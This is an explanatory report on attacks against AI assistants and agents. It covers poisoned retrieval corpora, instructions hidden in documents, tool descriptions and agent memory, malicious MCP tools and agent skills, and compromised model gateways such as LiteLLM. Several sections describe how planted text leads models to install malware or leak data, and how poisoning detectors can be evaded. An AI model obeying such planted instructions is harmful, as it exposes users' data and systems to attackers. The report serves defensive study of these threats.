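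*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a different poisoning attack succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4. These rates match 7, 9 and 14 successes out of 15, so the test may have been very small.

Korn also tested false passages written without any tricks to get them retrieved or to discredit other sources. The two conditions give a simple estimate of how often such a passage succeeds:

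success rate ≈ share retrieved × share of those that change the answer

With an ordinary single search, software retrieved the plain passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the passage changed 52.1% of those answers. Together, these rates give 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured over all questions. For CorruptRAG, the retrieval rate was about 100%, and 83.0% of those answers changed. The plain passages imitate honest errors, so even without an attacker, an outdated manual could mislead Calder's assistant about half the time it was retrieved.

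### Instructions hidden in documents

A false fact changes what the model says about a subject. A planted instruction tells the model what to do, and it can have nothing to do with the question. If the model only answers questions, both end in bad text. If it can use tools, the instruction can end in an action. (Instructions can also hide in the descriptions of the tools themselves.)

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted document could get an AI agent to install malware. They gave agents a document search and access to a computer's command line, then planted a document containing an encoded malicious program and a message meant to persuade the agent to run it. If the attack worked, the agent installed the program while answering a user's ordinary question, and still gave the expected answer.

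Fifteen of the 18 models tested (83.3%) could be made to do this. Seventeen complied when the attacker typed the request directly. All 18 ran the program when another agent passed on the request, including models that had refused when it came from a document. These figures count models rather than attempts, so they don't predict how often a given model would fail. The models date from July 2025, and the agents had command-line access, which an assistant like Calder's lacks.

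In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that the same technique worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could exploit the flaw, called EchoLeak, by sending an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. Loading the image would then send the information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it hadn't affected any customers.

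Copilot's corpus included the employee's inbox, and anyone who knows the address can send email to it. A company may consider such a corpus internal even though outsiders write part of it.

### False notes in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes from one session and retrieve them in later ones. This memory is a retrieval corpus that the agent writes, so an attacker can corrupt it by influencing what the agent saves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary queries to the agent and achieved 98.2% injection success. That figure measures how often the malicious record gets into memory. The share of later tasks that go wrong can be lower.

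If Calder's assistant kept one memory for all customers, a dishonest customer could leave a note that affects an honest one weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found this delay in many attacks on agents, which were often planted in one component and took effect in another. This makes clean-up harder, because Calder could find and delete a false forum post but miss a note based on it, unless the system had recorded where each note came from.

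### Controlling and recording who writes

Researchers have proposed many more defences than they have tested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard meant to stop it, but only 278 had been directly assessed, and strong protection was uncommon.

The simplest defence is to restrict who can add or change documents. The restrictions have to cover the whole corpus, because the attacks by Zhurekbay and colleagues need only one passage of up to 100 words. The drawback is that some information will be missing or late. Calder could drop the repair forum, for example, but it would lose fixes for old boilers that aren't in any manual. None of these studies measured how much information is lost or delayed. Restrictions also don't stop a dishonest employee, and they can't protect an inbox that exists to receive messages from strangers.

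Calder could also record the source of each passage when it enters the corpus. The software has to store this record separately from the text, because an attacker can write any source into a passage. DenialRAG's planted texts, for instance, end by citing official records. With reliable source records, Calder could delete everything from a dishonest contributor and find the copies. It could also count five posts from one account as one source. The records would show who supplied a claim but not whether it is true, and none of these studies measured the work of keeping them.

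### Comparing answers across passages

Other defences try to limit the influence of a false passage that gets in. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of these. The table gives DenialRAG's success rates on Natural Questions.

| Defence | How it works | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 69% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 78% | 55% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of what it reads | 86% | 19% |
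| TrustRAG | Removes passages that conflict with other evidence or the model's own knowledge | 53% | 36% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 77% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote | 17% | 15% |

RobustRAG was the only defense that worked well on both models, because a false passage can affect only its own group's vote. It was weaker on HotpotQA, where the DenialRAG attack still succeeded 37% of the time on each model. It also fails if an attacker can plant enough false passages to control most of the groups' votes.

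AstuteRAG's 8% probably overstates how well it would protect companies, because the defence depends on what the model learned in training. The test questions were about general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 could probably have answered many of them without retrieval. Companies tend to use retrieval for information that can't be in the model's training data, such as the correct pressure for a boiler released last month.

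Dahal and Xiong looked for harm that these success rates don't measure. They asked the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without each defence. With one planted text, a version of RobustRAG's voting prevented the false answer on 15 HotpotQA questions but caused it on 15 others. Those counts include answers that only mention the claim. Under TrustRAG, the totals were 20 prevented and 20 caused. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 16 of the prevented failures were real, but only six of the new ones were. In the other 14, the defended answer had mentioned the false claim while questioning it.

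Dahal and Xiong also measured how the defences affect answers when no documents have been poisoned. On 200 Natural Questions, voting turned 17 answers the judge had rated correct into wrong ones, while 56 stayed correct. On HotpotQA, the figures were 5 and 59. For TrustRAG, the judge couldn't determine whether 139 of the 200 answers to Natural Questions were right, so this test doesn't show how much that defence reduces accuracy. The judge agreed with human reviewers on only about half of the correctness decisions, and Dahal and Xiong treat these results as preliminary.

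Simple warnings can backfire on a weak model. When Dahal and Xiong told Llama-3-8B to be careful with unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA. InstructRAG's more developed instructions worked well on GPT-5.2 but barely affected Mistral-7B, so a company would have to test a warning on the model it uses.

More elaborate comparison can do more harm than good. Korn tested a system in which ten agents each read one passage and then debate the answer. With nothing planted, the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 56.6%, compared with about 92% for a single search. The CorruptRAG attack still succeeded on 45.5% of the questions the system could normally answer. The debates took up 72% of the whole study's computing time, partly because the agents ran one after another. Korn rebuilt the system with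 a different model from the one used in the original, which may have made it perform worse.

Two other designs kept the normal accuracy of about 92%. An agent that could search repeatedly cut CorruptRAG's success rate from 81.9% to 43.8%. A system that wrote code to examine all passages from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, cut the rate to 24.4%. Korn's experiment can't separate the benefit of better reasoning from that of outnumbering one false passage with thousands of unpoisoned ones.

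An option that needs fewer resources is to look for odd patterns in the similarity scores. Dahal and Xiong set two such detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. With one planted text, each caught 59 of 60 false HotpotQA answers. With five, neither caught any of 96. A lone planted text probably stands out because its score is much higher than the others, and that gap disappears when every retrieved passage is planted. An attacker can therefore defeat the detectors by planting more texts, which also makes the attack more effective.

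### Tracing a bad answer to its document

If a customer reports that the assistant recommended 2.5 bar, Calder can look for the passage responsible, provided it logged which passages the model read. Calder can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again, but if several planted passages make the same claim, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

Asking the question with each passage alone works better. Dahal and Xiong found that, for 91 of 92 false answers on Natural Questions with five planted texts, at least one of the texts reproduced the false answer by itself. The method takes one extra model call per passage, or five when k = 5. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, a more systematic method for identifying the texts in a corpus responsible for a wrong answer.

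Tracing can begin only after somebody notices a mistake. It identifies the passages that support an answer but doesn't show whether they are deliberately false, mistaken or correct. An engineer still has to check them against a reliable source, such as the boiler's printed manual.

### True documents chosen to mislead

A dishonest contributor can corrupt a corpus by choosing which genuine documents to include. Suppose a pump manufacturer gives Calder forum posts about a rival's pump. Every post is genuine, but the manufacturer has included all the reports of failures and left out the far more numerous posts from satisfied owners. When a customer asks whether the pump is reliable, the search returns five accounts of failures, and the assistant advises against buying it.

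The defences described above would do little here. Restricting who can write won't keep the posts out if Calder has approved the manufacturer as a contributor. If the source records name only the original authors, they will be accurate and the sources will look varied. Comparing the five passages will lead to a more confident answer, because they all agree. Tracing the answer to its sources will lead to five true posts, so an engineer who checks them will find nothing to delete.

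The closest published test is an attack by Dahal and Xiong in which the planted passage is meant to mislead only when combined with an honest one. Llama-3-8B gave the false answer to 27 of 311 questions, but only seven of those answers needed both passages. The larger Llama model gave no false answers that needed both. The attack was weak, but it aimed at one specific false answer, so the result is little evidence about selection, which misleads by leaving information out of the corpus.

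Source records would help if they also named whoever chose the posts. Calder could then see that all its evidence about the pump came through a competitor, and compare that evidence with a random sample from the forum. For the comparison, it would need access to the posts the competitor left out.

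## Malicious tools, plugins and agent skills

A malicious tool adds the attacker's own code to an agent, which runs that code as part of its normal work. By contrast, an attacker who plants a document can only get the agent to misuse tools it already has.

### How an agent learns about a tool

A model normally chooses a tool without seeing its code. It relies on a short text giving the tool's name, a description of what it does, and the inputs it expects. Many tools supply this text through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server offers the tools, and the client, which is the agent's own software, requests them.

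Calder's assistant might use the courier firm's tool like this:

1. The client asks the courier's server which tools it offers. The server returns the name "track_delivery", a sentence describing it, and a note that it needs an order number.
2. The client puts this text in the model's input.
3. When a customer asks where her thermostat is, the model calls track_delivery with her order number. The courier's code runs and returns "Out for delivery", and the model passes this on to her.

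If the courier runs the code on its own server, the code receives only what the client sends. It can usually reach much more if Calder's engineers install it on Calder's server. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that an installed tool doesn't automatically see the conversation but inherits the agent's access to files. Those files often include the agent's memory, documents and passwords.

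An agent skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts. According to Anthropic, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup, then reads the full instructions when a task needs them. A skill for handling product returns, for example, could list the questions to ask a customer and include a script that prints a return label. "Plugin" is a looser word for an add-on that may contain tools, skills or both.

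### Three attacks through the courier tool

Suppose Calder installs a courier tool with harmful code. The tool looks up the parcel and returns the correct delivery status, but it also copies the file containing Calder's API keys to an outside server. The customer and the model receive only the delivery status.

An attacker can also leave the code clean and hide instructions in the tool's description. For example, the attacker could add a sentence instructing the model to put the customer's address and earlier messages in a "notes" field in every request. If the model obeyed, a remote tool would receive information that its own code could not have collected. The attacker could also use the description to instruct the model to misuse a different tool, so the courier tool could do harm without anyone calling it. Instructions planted in documents work similarly, but a search has to retrieve the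 document first, whereas the client usually supplies tool descriptions from the start.

In the third attack, the tool is harmless when Calder's engineers approve it and becomes harmful later. The courier might sell the tool to a dishonest company, or an attacker might take over the account that publishes it. The buyer or the attacker could then change the tool's code or description.

Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 distinct attacks, and the largest class was attacks on tools, MCP and the actions agents take. They counted published methods, so the catalogue doesn't show which attacks are most common in practice.

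### Generating malicious tools for a few cents

Earlier research focused on how attackers write names and descriptions that get a tool installed and selected. Hu, Jia and colleagues studied the harmful code instead. They defined 13 behaviours, including stealing files, misusing passwords, inserting false records into the agent's memory, deleting data and keeping the processor busy. They built MalTool, which uses a language model to write tools with a chosen behaviour.

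MalTool runs each new tool in an isolated test environment and checks its actual effect. For file theft, for instance, a test server has to receive the complete file. MalTool also rejects tools that are too similar to earlier ones, because a scanner that recognised one could easily recognise the rest. To measure similarity, it breaks the code into structural pieces, such as a loop and its contents, and ignores the variable names. If piece s appears A_s times in one tool and B_s times in another, their similarity is

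J(A, B) = Σ min(A_s, B_s) / Σ max(A_s, B_s).

Suppose one tool contains a certain loop twice and a function call three times, and a newer tool contains the same loop once and the same call three times. Their similarity is (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. This exceeds MalTool's limit of 0.7, so it would reject the newer tool and prompt the model for a different structure.

The team first used three open models whose safety training other people had removed. Without the checks, between 2% and 100% of the tools worked, depending on the model and the behaviour. With the checks, all of them worked because MalTool discards failures, so the number of attempts is more informative. With feedback about rejected tools, each model needed fewer than seven attempts on average for every behaviour.

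Safety training made little difference. The original versions of the three models needed 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for the altered versions. Commercial models also produced working tools, at an average cost per tool of $0.013 with GPT-4o, $0.016 with Gemini 3 Pro, $0.017 with GPT-5.2 and $0.033 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, 1,300 tools would cost about $17 to $43, though an attacker would still have to persuade people to install them.

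### How six scanners performed

The researchers tested scanners on 1,300 purely malicious tools and 5,727 trojans, which were real tools from public catalogues with harmful code added. They ran 130 of the trojans by hand, and all of them performed both their advertised function and the harmful one. For comparison, they scanned 1,147 code repositories containing 4,846 tools they presumed harmless.

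The first two results columns show the published rates averaged over the 13 behaviours. The last column combines the rates for different kinds of repository, weighted by size.

| Scanner | Harmful-only tools missed | Trojans missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
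| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep look for suspicious patterns in code. The Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup scanners use language models and were made for agent tools. Because of a usage limit, the team tested VirusTotal on only 1,300 of the trojans.

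The scanners often disagreed about the same samples. Of 100 tools that searched for stored passwords, Bandit missed 11 and Cisco's scanner missed 97. Of 100 that downloaded an attacker's program, Cisco's missed seven and AntGroup's missed 96. Of 100 that inserted false database records, Bandit missed 10, while Cisco's and AntGroup's missed them all. A clean result from one scanner therefore depends heavily on which behaviours it can detect.

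Using all six scanners together finds more malicious tools but produces too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose Calder scanned 10,000 tools, of which 100 were trojans. At the rates in the table, the combined scanners would catch 92 trojans and flag about 6,500 benign tools. Cisco's scanner would catch only 37 trojans but flag about 60 benign tools, so a much larger share of its warnings would be correct. The comparison is rough because the study counted false alarms by repository rather than by tool.

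The combined scanners had the highest accuracy in the paper, at 81.4%, but 7,027 of the 8,174 test items were malicious, so a program that labelled everything malicious would have scored 86%.

Some of the tools treated as benign could have been malicious. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of these tools that the combined scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. All the attacks were in the code, so the results don't measure how well the scanners find instructions hidden in a tool's description.

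### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers were already publishing malicious skills in early 2026. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills on the site found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

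Koi attributed 335 of the skills to what appeared to be one campaign. They posed as useful add-ons, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own. Their documentation told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows, this was a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software couldn't inspect. On macOS, it was a command to paste into the terminal. Both installed malware that stole passwords and other private data. A scanner that examined only a skill's scripts would have missed the instructions in its documentation. The false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter used much the same trick.

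Three of the other six skills used a fake login program. Two others were prediction-market tools with a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code. An ordinary market search activated the backdoor and gave the attacker a command line on the user's computer. The last skill claimed to report the weather but sent the assistant's file of stored credentials to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700. That total was more than double the earlier one, but the malicious share of the marketplace had fallen from 11.9% to at most 7.7%. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks. All three companies sell security products, and the samples differ, so neither figure is a reliable rate for skills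 in general. Koi didn't report how many people had installed the skills or run the malware.

### What else a skill installs

Calder's engineers could read every line of a skill and still miss a malicious component in another skill it uses. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured these dependencies in 1,434,046 public skills from a catalogue of GitHub files. Their software searched each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for references to other skills, software packages and outside services. It had an F1 score of 0.95 on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand.

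It found at least one dependency in 36.6% of the skills, but only 1.4% had a metadata field for listing dependencies. Most skills didn't state a version either. Users also couldn't reliably identify a skill by its name, because 58.7% of skills shared a name with at least one other, usually one with different content.

A typical skill added few indirect dependencies, but some added many. A skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but it depended on 1,754 packages through those three skills. Among skills with dependencies, 22.4% acquired packages only through other skills, so a reviewer who read only the main file would not have seen those packages.

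The researchers then looked for components that others had already reported as malicious or vulnerable:

- Known malicious skills affected 194 skills. For 26 of them (13.4%), the only connection was through another skill's dependencies.
- MCP services with reported security problems affected 29 skills, 27 of them only indirectly.
- The JavaScript package axios, which attackers had once compromised, appeared in the dependencies of 3,413 skills. In 3,345 cases the connection was indirect.

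The axios figure doesn't mean that 3,413 skills installed malware. Many of the installation commands didn't specify a version, so they would install whichever version the user's package source supplied that day. The same command could be safe when a reviewer tested it and harmful a week later. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers record the exact version and source of every dependency.

Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Koi had given ClawHub its full list, which included a skill named clawhub1. Jia and colleagues later found copies of clawhub1 in a GitHub repository, where other skills could still depend on it.

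### What a user's approval covers

The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse any tool call, and that the client show the inputs before sending them. Its section on tools lists separate security duties for servers and clients. The mandatory ones all fall on the server, which has no reason to carry them out if it is malicious.

Even a careful approval covers only what the reviewer saw. When Calder's engineers approve the courier tool, they approve its current description and code, run with the agent's current permissions, all of which can change later.

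The description is the easiest to monitor. MCP lets the list of tools change and recommends that servers announce changes, but its section on tools doesn't require the client to ask the user for approval again. Calder's client could save the approved description and input list, compare them with each new copy, and block the tool if anything differed. This check wouldn't depend on the courier announcing the change.

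Changes to the code are harder to detect. Calder can pin an installed tool to the version its engineers reviewed, but that isn't enough if the tool or skill downloads other packages without fixed versions. If the code runs on the courier's server, the courier can replace it and still send the client the same description that Calder approved.

A tool's permissions can change without the courier doing anything. If Calder later connects the assistant to its refund system and stores the new key on the same server, an installed courier tool might be able to read that key, even though nobody considered refunds when approving the tool. Similarly, Unit 42 notes that skills can act through the agent's logged-in accounts because nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority.

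Calder could instead require approval for every call. A person who read the inputs might notice a customer's earlier messages in the "notes" field and refuse. But they would have no reason to refuse a call containing only an order number, even if the code that received it then copied the API keys. Calder's customers also expect answers when no engineer is available, and they can't judge for themselves whether a tool is safe.

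So approval isn't enough, though it can stop some attacks if the software asks again after every change it detects. The software can't detect changes to code on someone else's server. Calder's protection against those changes depends on how little information the assistant sends and which actions the tool's reply can lead it to take.

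## Misconfigured and compromised model gateways

Calder's assistant can limit what it sends the courier to an order number, but it has to send its gateway the full text of every difficult question so that the gateway can forward it. The gateway also holds the key used to pay for the answers.

### What happens to a request

When a customer asks something that Calder's own model can't handle, the assistant sends the gateway the question, the retrieved manual pages and the customer's earlier messages. It also sends a virtual key issued by the gateway, which the commercial provider would reject. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the gateway checks this key, picks one of the company's provider accounts, attaches that account's real key and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back and records how many tokens the request used. It may also spread requests over several accounts,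 cap how many each application can send, and switch to another account when one fails.

Encryption protects the connection on each side of the gateway, but the gateway has to decrypt everything, so anyone who controls it can read and change questions and answers.

Calder still has good reasons to run a gateway. Without one, the support assistant, the marketing team's writing tool and the programmers' coding agents would each need a copy of the provider's key, and any copy could leak. The gateway also lets Calder cancel the marketing tool's virtual key without disturbing the others. But a break-in at the gateway exposes every provider key and every application's conversations at once. As with the shared logging package in the earlier calculation, compromises become rarer but much larger.

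### Wrong settings, software flaws and malicious releases

A misconfigured gateway works as its makers intended, but the operator's settings let in unauthorized users. The operator can usually fix this the same day, without a software update.

Correct settings may not protect a gateway from a flaw in its code. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer describe a SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, the open-source gateway their company makes. Under certain conditions, an attacker could put database commands where the virtual key should be, and the gateway would pass them to its database while checking the key. Requiring a valid key gave no protection because the attacker didn't need one.

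Another LiteLLM flaw let any user with a valid virtual key redirect a request to a server of their choice, and the gateway would send its real provider key there (*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, 2026). LiteLLM's list of settings that callers weren't allowed to change was incomplete, and the check didn't look inside nested fields. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a third flaw, which let an ordinary user create a key that worked for administrators' functions. The remedy for all three is to upgrade LiteLLM and replace any keys that may have leaked.

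An attacker who publishes a malicious release gets in when users upgrade to it. Rolling back removes the malicious package but doesn't recover anything it has already stolen.

### Servers that answer anyone

The simplest misconfiguration is a server that accepts requests without a key. The best recent measurement covers Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware and a service for sharing them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet daily for a year and counted the addresses where an Ollama server responded. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026, with a peak of 16,821 in April 2025.

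The study found 152,137 different addresses over the year. About 26% appeared on only one day, while 10% appeared on at least 90 days. The study counts a server twice if its address changes, so the total probably overstates the number of servers and the daily figures are a better guide.

Ollama has no built-in authentication. When installed directly on a computer, it accepts connections only from that computer by default. But its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program, accepts connections from anywhere when users follow the standard instructions, and many tutorials tell users to configure ordinary installations the same way. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then use the models, delete them and create new ones. Someone could in principle replace the model behind another company's application with a different one of the same name.

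Few owners of exposed servers upgraded them. For five known flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. Some owners may have replaced the server and received a new address, which these figures would not count as an upgrade.

Not every reachable server does what a stranger asks. In a sample of 384 Ollama services, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found that 75% listed their models without authentication and 57% responded to a chat request.

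Xu and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other server software, and a gateway is a different kind of program. But an open gateway could cost its owner more than an open Ollama server, because a stranger can run up a bill with a commercial provider instead of using the owner's hardware.

People are already looking for such gateways. The security company GreyNoise ran decoy servers to observe attackers and reported the results in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. Starting on 28 December 2025, two IP addresses made 80,469 connections to the servers in eleven days, trying the names of models from every major provider. The messages were harmless, most often just "hi", and were probably meant to find out which model would reply. GreyNoise concluded, partly because the same addresses had been used to exploit other software, that professional attackers were compiling a list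 of misconfigured proxies that gave access to paid models. It didn't report what happened to the list.

### Over-broad keys and silent fallbacks

A gateway that requires a key can still allow too much access. In LiteLLM, the operator can restrict each virtual key to certain models or use a wildcard that covers all of one provider's models. A wildcard is meant to include models released later, regardless of price or capability. LiteLLM (2026) reported an incident in February 2026 in which a wildcard failed to cover a new model and blocked requests for it for about three hours. The company treated this as a fault because customers expected the new model to work automatically.

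Calder's assistant needs access to only one named model and a modest spending limit. The theft of a key with those restrictions would do little damage, but a stolen key with wildcard model access and no spending limit could pay for a stranger's programming projects for weeks.

Operators can also configure a gateway to use a second model when the first fails. Suppose an outage moves the traffic for Calder's assistant from a model Calder has tested thoroughly to one it hasn't tested for the job. Customers still get answers, so an engineer who checks only whether requests succeed won't notice the switch. If the second model belongs to a different company, that company also receives customers' messages, and Calder's privacy notice may not mention it.

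A LiteLLM defect in July 2026 shows how long a change can go unnoticed when requests keep succeeding. Two versions broke the cache that lets Anthropic's models reuse text they have already processed, affecting programmers who used Claude Code through Amazon's service. Daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem. The answers were still correct, so the only signs were the cache statistics and the bill. The fix came on 10 July, six days after the problem began. A silent fallback could be harder to spot, since the second model may well be cheaper. Calder could record which model wrote each answer and set an alarm for any change.

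### Keys in the logs

A gateway's logs can contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (18 March 2026) describes a leak involving guardrails, which are checks that operators add to examine requests or answers. Some custom guardrails returned the entire request instead of just a result. LiteLLM then logged the request with its headers, which could include the caller's key in plain text. Administrators who could view spending records and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see the keys.

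The cause was a defect in LiteLLM's logging code, which should have removed the headers but didn't. The operator's choices affected only whether the defect did harm. A key leaked only if a guardrail returned the whole request, and only people with access to the logs could read it. LiteLLM fixed the defect in version 1.82.3 and lists its duration as unknown.

Monitoring software can have the same flaw. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* discloses that the company's tool could record provider keys and cloud credentials when an application passed them directly in a LiteLLM call. In both cases, upgrading stops new leaks but does not clean the old logs, so the operator also has to replace any keys those logs may contain.

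### Decoy gateways and a leaked key

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately exposed keys and gateways to see what people would do with them. They first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with people who resell access to models. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a reseller or somebody else had used it.

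They then set up decoy gateways, with vulnerable software on 20 domains and weak passwords on 20 other addresses. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper, reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some decoys became part of the chains of services that real developers used to reach models. The decoys handled about 2 billion billed tokens and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, and the traffic exposed 99 different credentials.

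Those developers had no practical way to know the decoys were there, because a developer enters the address of only the first service, which may pass requests to a second and a third. In 401 of the sessions (91%), Codex was also set to run commands without asking for approval, so anyone controlling the gateway could have changed a command in the model's answer, and the developer's computer would have run it.

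Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) summarises a similar experiment from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which gives this result some independent support. Somebody found a researcher's decoy server, gave it the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free services. A real coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history.

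The decoys were meant to be found, and Liu and colleagues used software from the resale market, so the experiment can't show how often intruders take over an ordinary company's gateway. It does show what they can gain from one. If Calder protected its gateway with a weak password, it could end up paying for strangers' programming while the intruder read its customers' conversations. (Some relay operators tamper with traffic deliberately, without any intruder.)

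### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. The LiteLLM project used Trivy to check its code, so everyone who installed LiteLLM also depended on Trivy being secure.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain how the attackers got in. Trivy's GitHub repository had an automatic process that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes and gave it access to the project's secrets. The attackers used it to steal an access token and take over the repository. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

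- 19 March: The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to malicious code, so a project that had pinned the add-on by label instead of by hash could still receive the malware.
- 20 March: They used stolen tokens to spread a worm through npm packages.
- 23 March: They compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company.
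- 24 March: They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's build system installed the newest Trivy each time it ran, without checking the version or hash. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify two other weaknesses: every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious Trivy could therefore read LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, which a scanner doesn't need, and send it to the attackers.

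At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, so anyone reviewing the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. Six days earlier, LiteLLM had told users to fix the logging defect by installing version 1.82.3 or later, which included both malicious versions.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads when it starts, so the code ran in every Python program on the machine, even those that didn't use LiteLLM. Eight months later, the code in the altered Microsoft packages also ran when Python started.

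The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also took the computer's environment variables, where operators often keep provider keys. It encrypted the stolen data so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

The malware also installed a second program that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it tried to copy this program to every machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM didn't remove the second program, so Datadog advised victims to rebuild affected systems and replace every credential the malware could have reached.

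### 40 minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but PyPI's *Incident Report* says 2 hours 32 minutes. A user first raised a warning after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the versions about 1 hour 13 minutes later. LiteLLM doesn't explain its figure, and it also says that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, may have been affected.

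PyPI's download figures favour the longer time. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and they downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. A week has 10,080 minutes, and 2 hours 32 minutes is 152 minutes:

- normal installs: 15 to 20 million / 10,080 ≈ 1,490 to 1,980 per minute
- malicious downloads over 152 minutes: 119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 per minute
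- malicious downloads over 40 minutes: 119,000 / 40 ≈ 2,980 per minute

If the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, people would have downloaded them at least 1.5 times as fast as they normally download all versions of LiteLLM combined, which would require an unusual surge in traffic.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the share of users who hadn't pinned LiteLLM, because in general only unpinned installs would have picked up the new releases. Dividing 780 by the normal rate gives 39% to 52%, and PyPI puts the share at about 40% to 50%.

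This is a rough estimate because it compares a few hours with a weekly average. The attack happened on a Tuesday during the European working day. If normal traffic at that time was twice PyPI's average of about 1,700 installs a minute, the unpinned share would be only 23%. Security companies and mirror sites also download new releases without running them. Still, even 23% would mean that many systems installed whatever appeared on PyPI that morning.

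Nobody knows how many organisations lost credentials. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count. Some pipelines may have installed the package from a shared copy, or the figure may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never received a malicious version. The summary doesn't explain the count, so neither figure is reliable enough to use as a total.

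### Why the official Docker image escaped

LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official Docker image weren't affected. The image's build instructions pin its dependencies to exact versions and didn't use the compromised PyPI packages. An image that Calder had downloaded the week before would also have stayed the same when the new versions appeared. But if Calder's engineers had built their own image that morning with an unpinned install command, it could have contained the malware. The malware could also have reached a project that had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework that required it.

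Pinning may not fully explain why the official image was unaffected. Dholakia and Jaff list the credentials for publishing Docker images among those available in the build environment, so the attackers could have tried to publish a malicious image under LiteLLM's name. Pinned dependencies inside the genuine image wouldn't have stopped them. In October, an attacker compromised LiteLLM's release process again, and the malicious version did reach the image registries.

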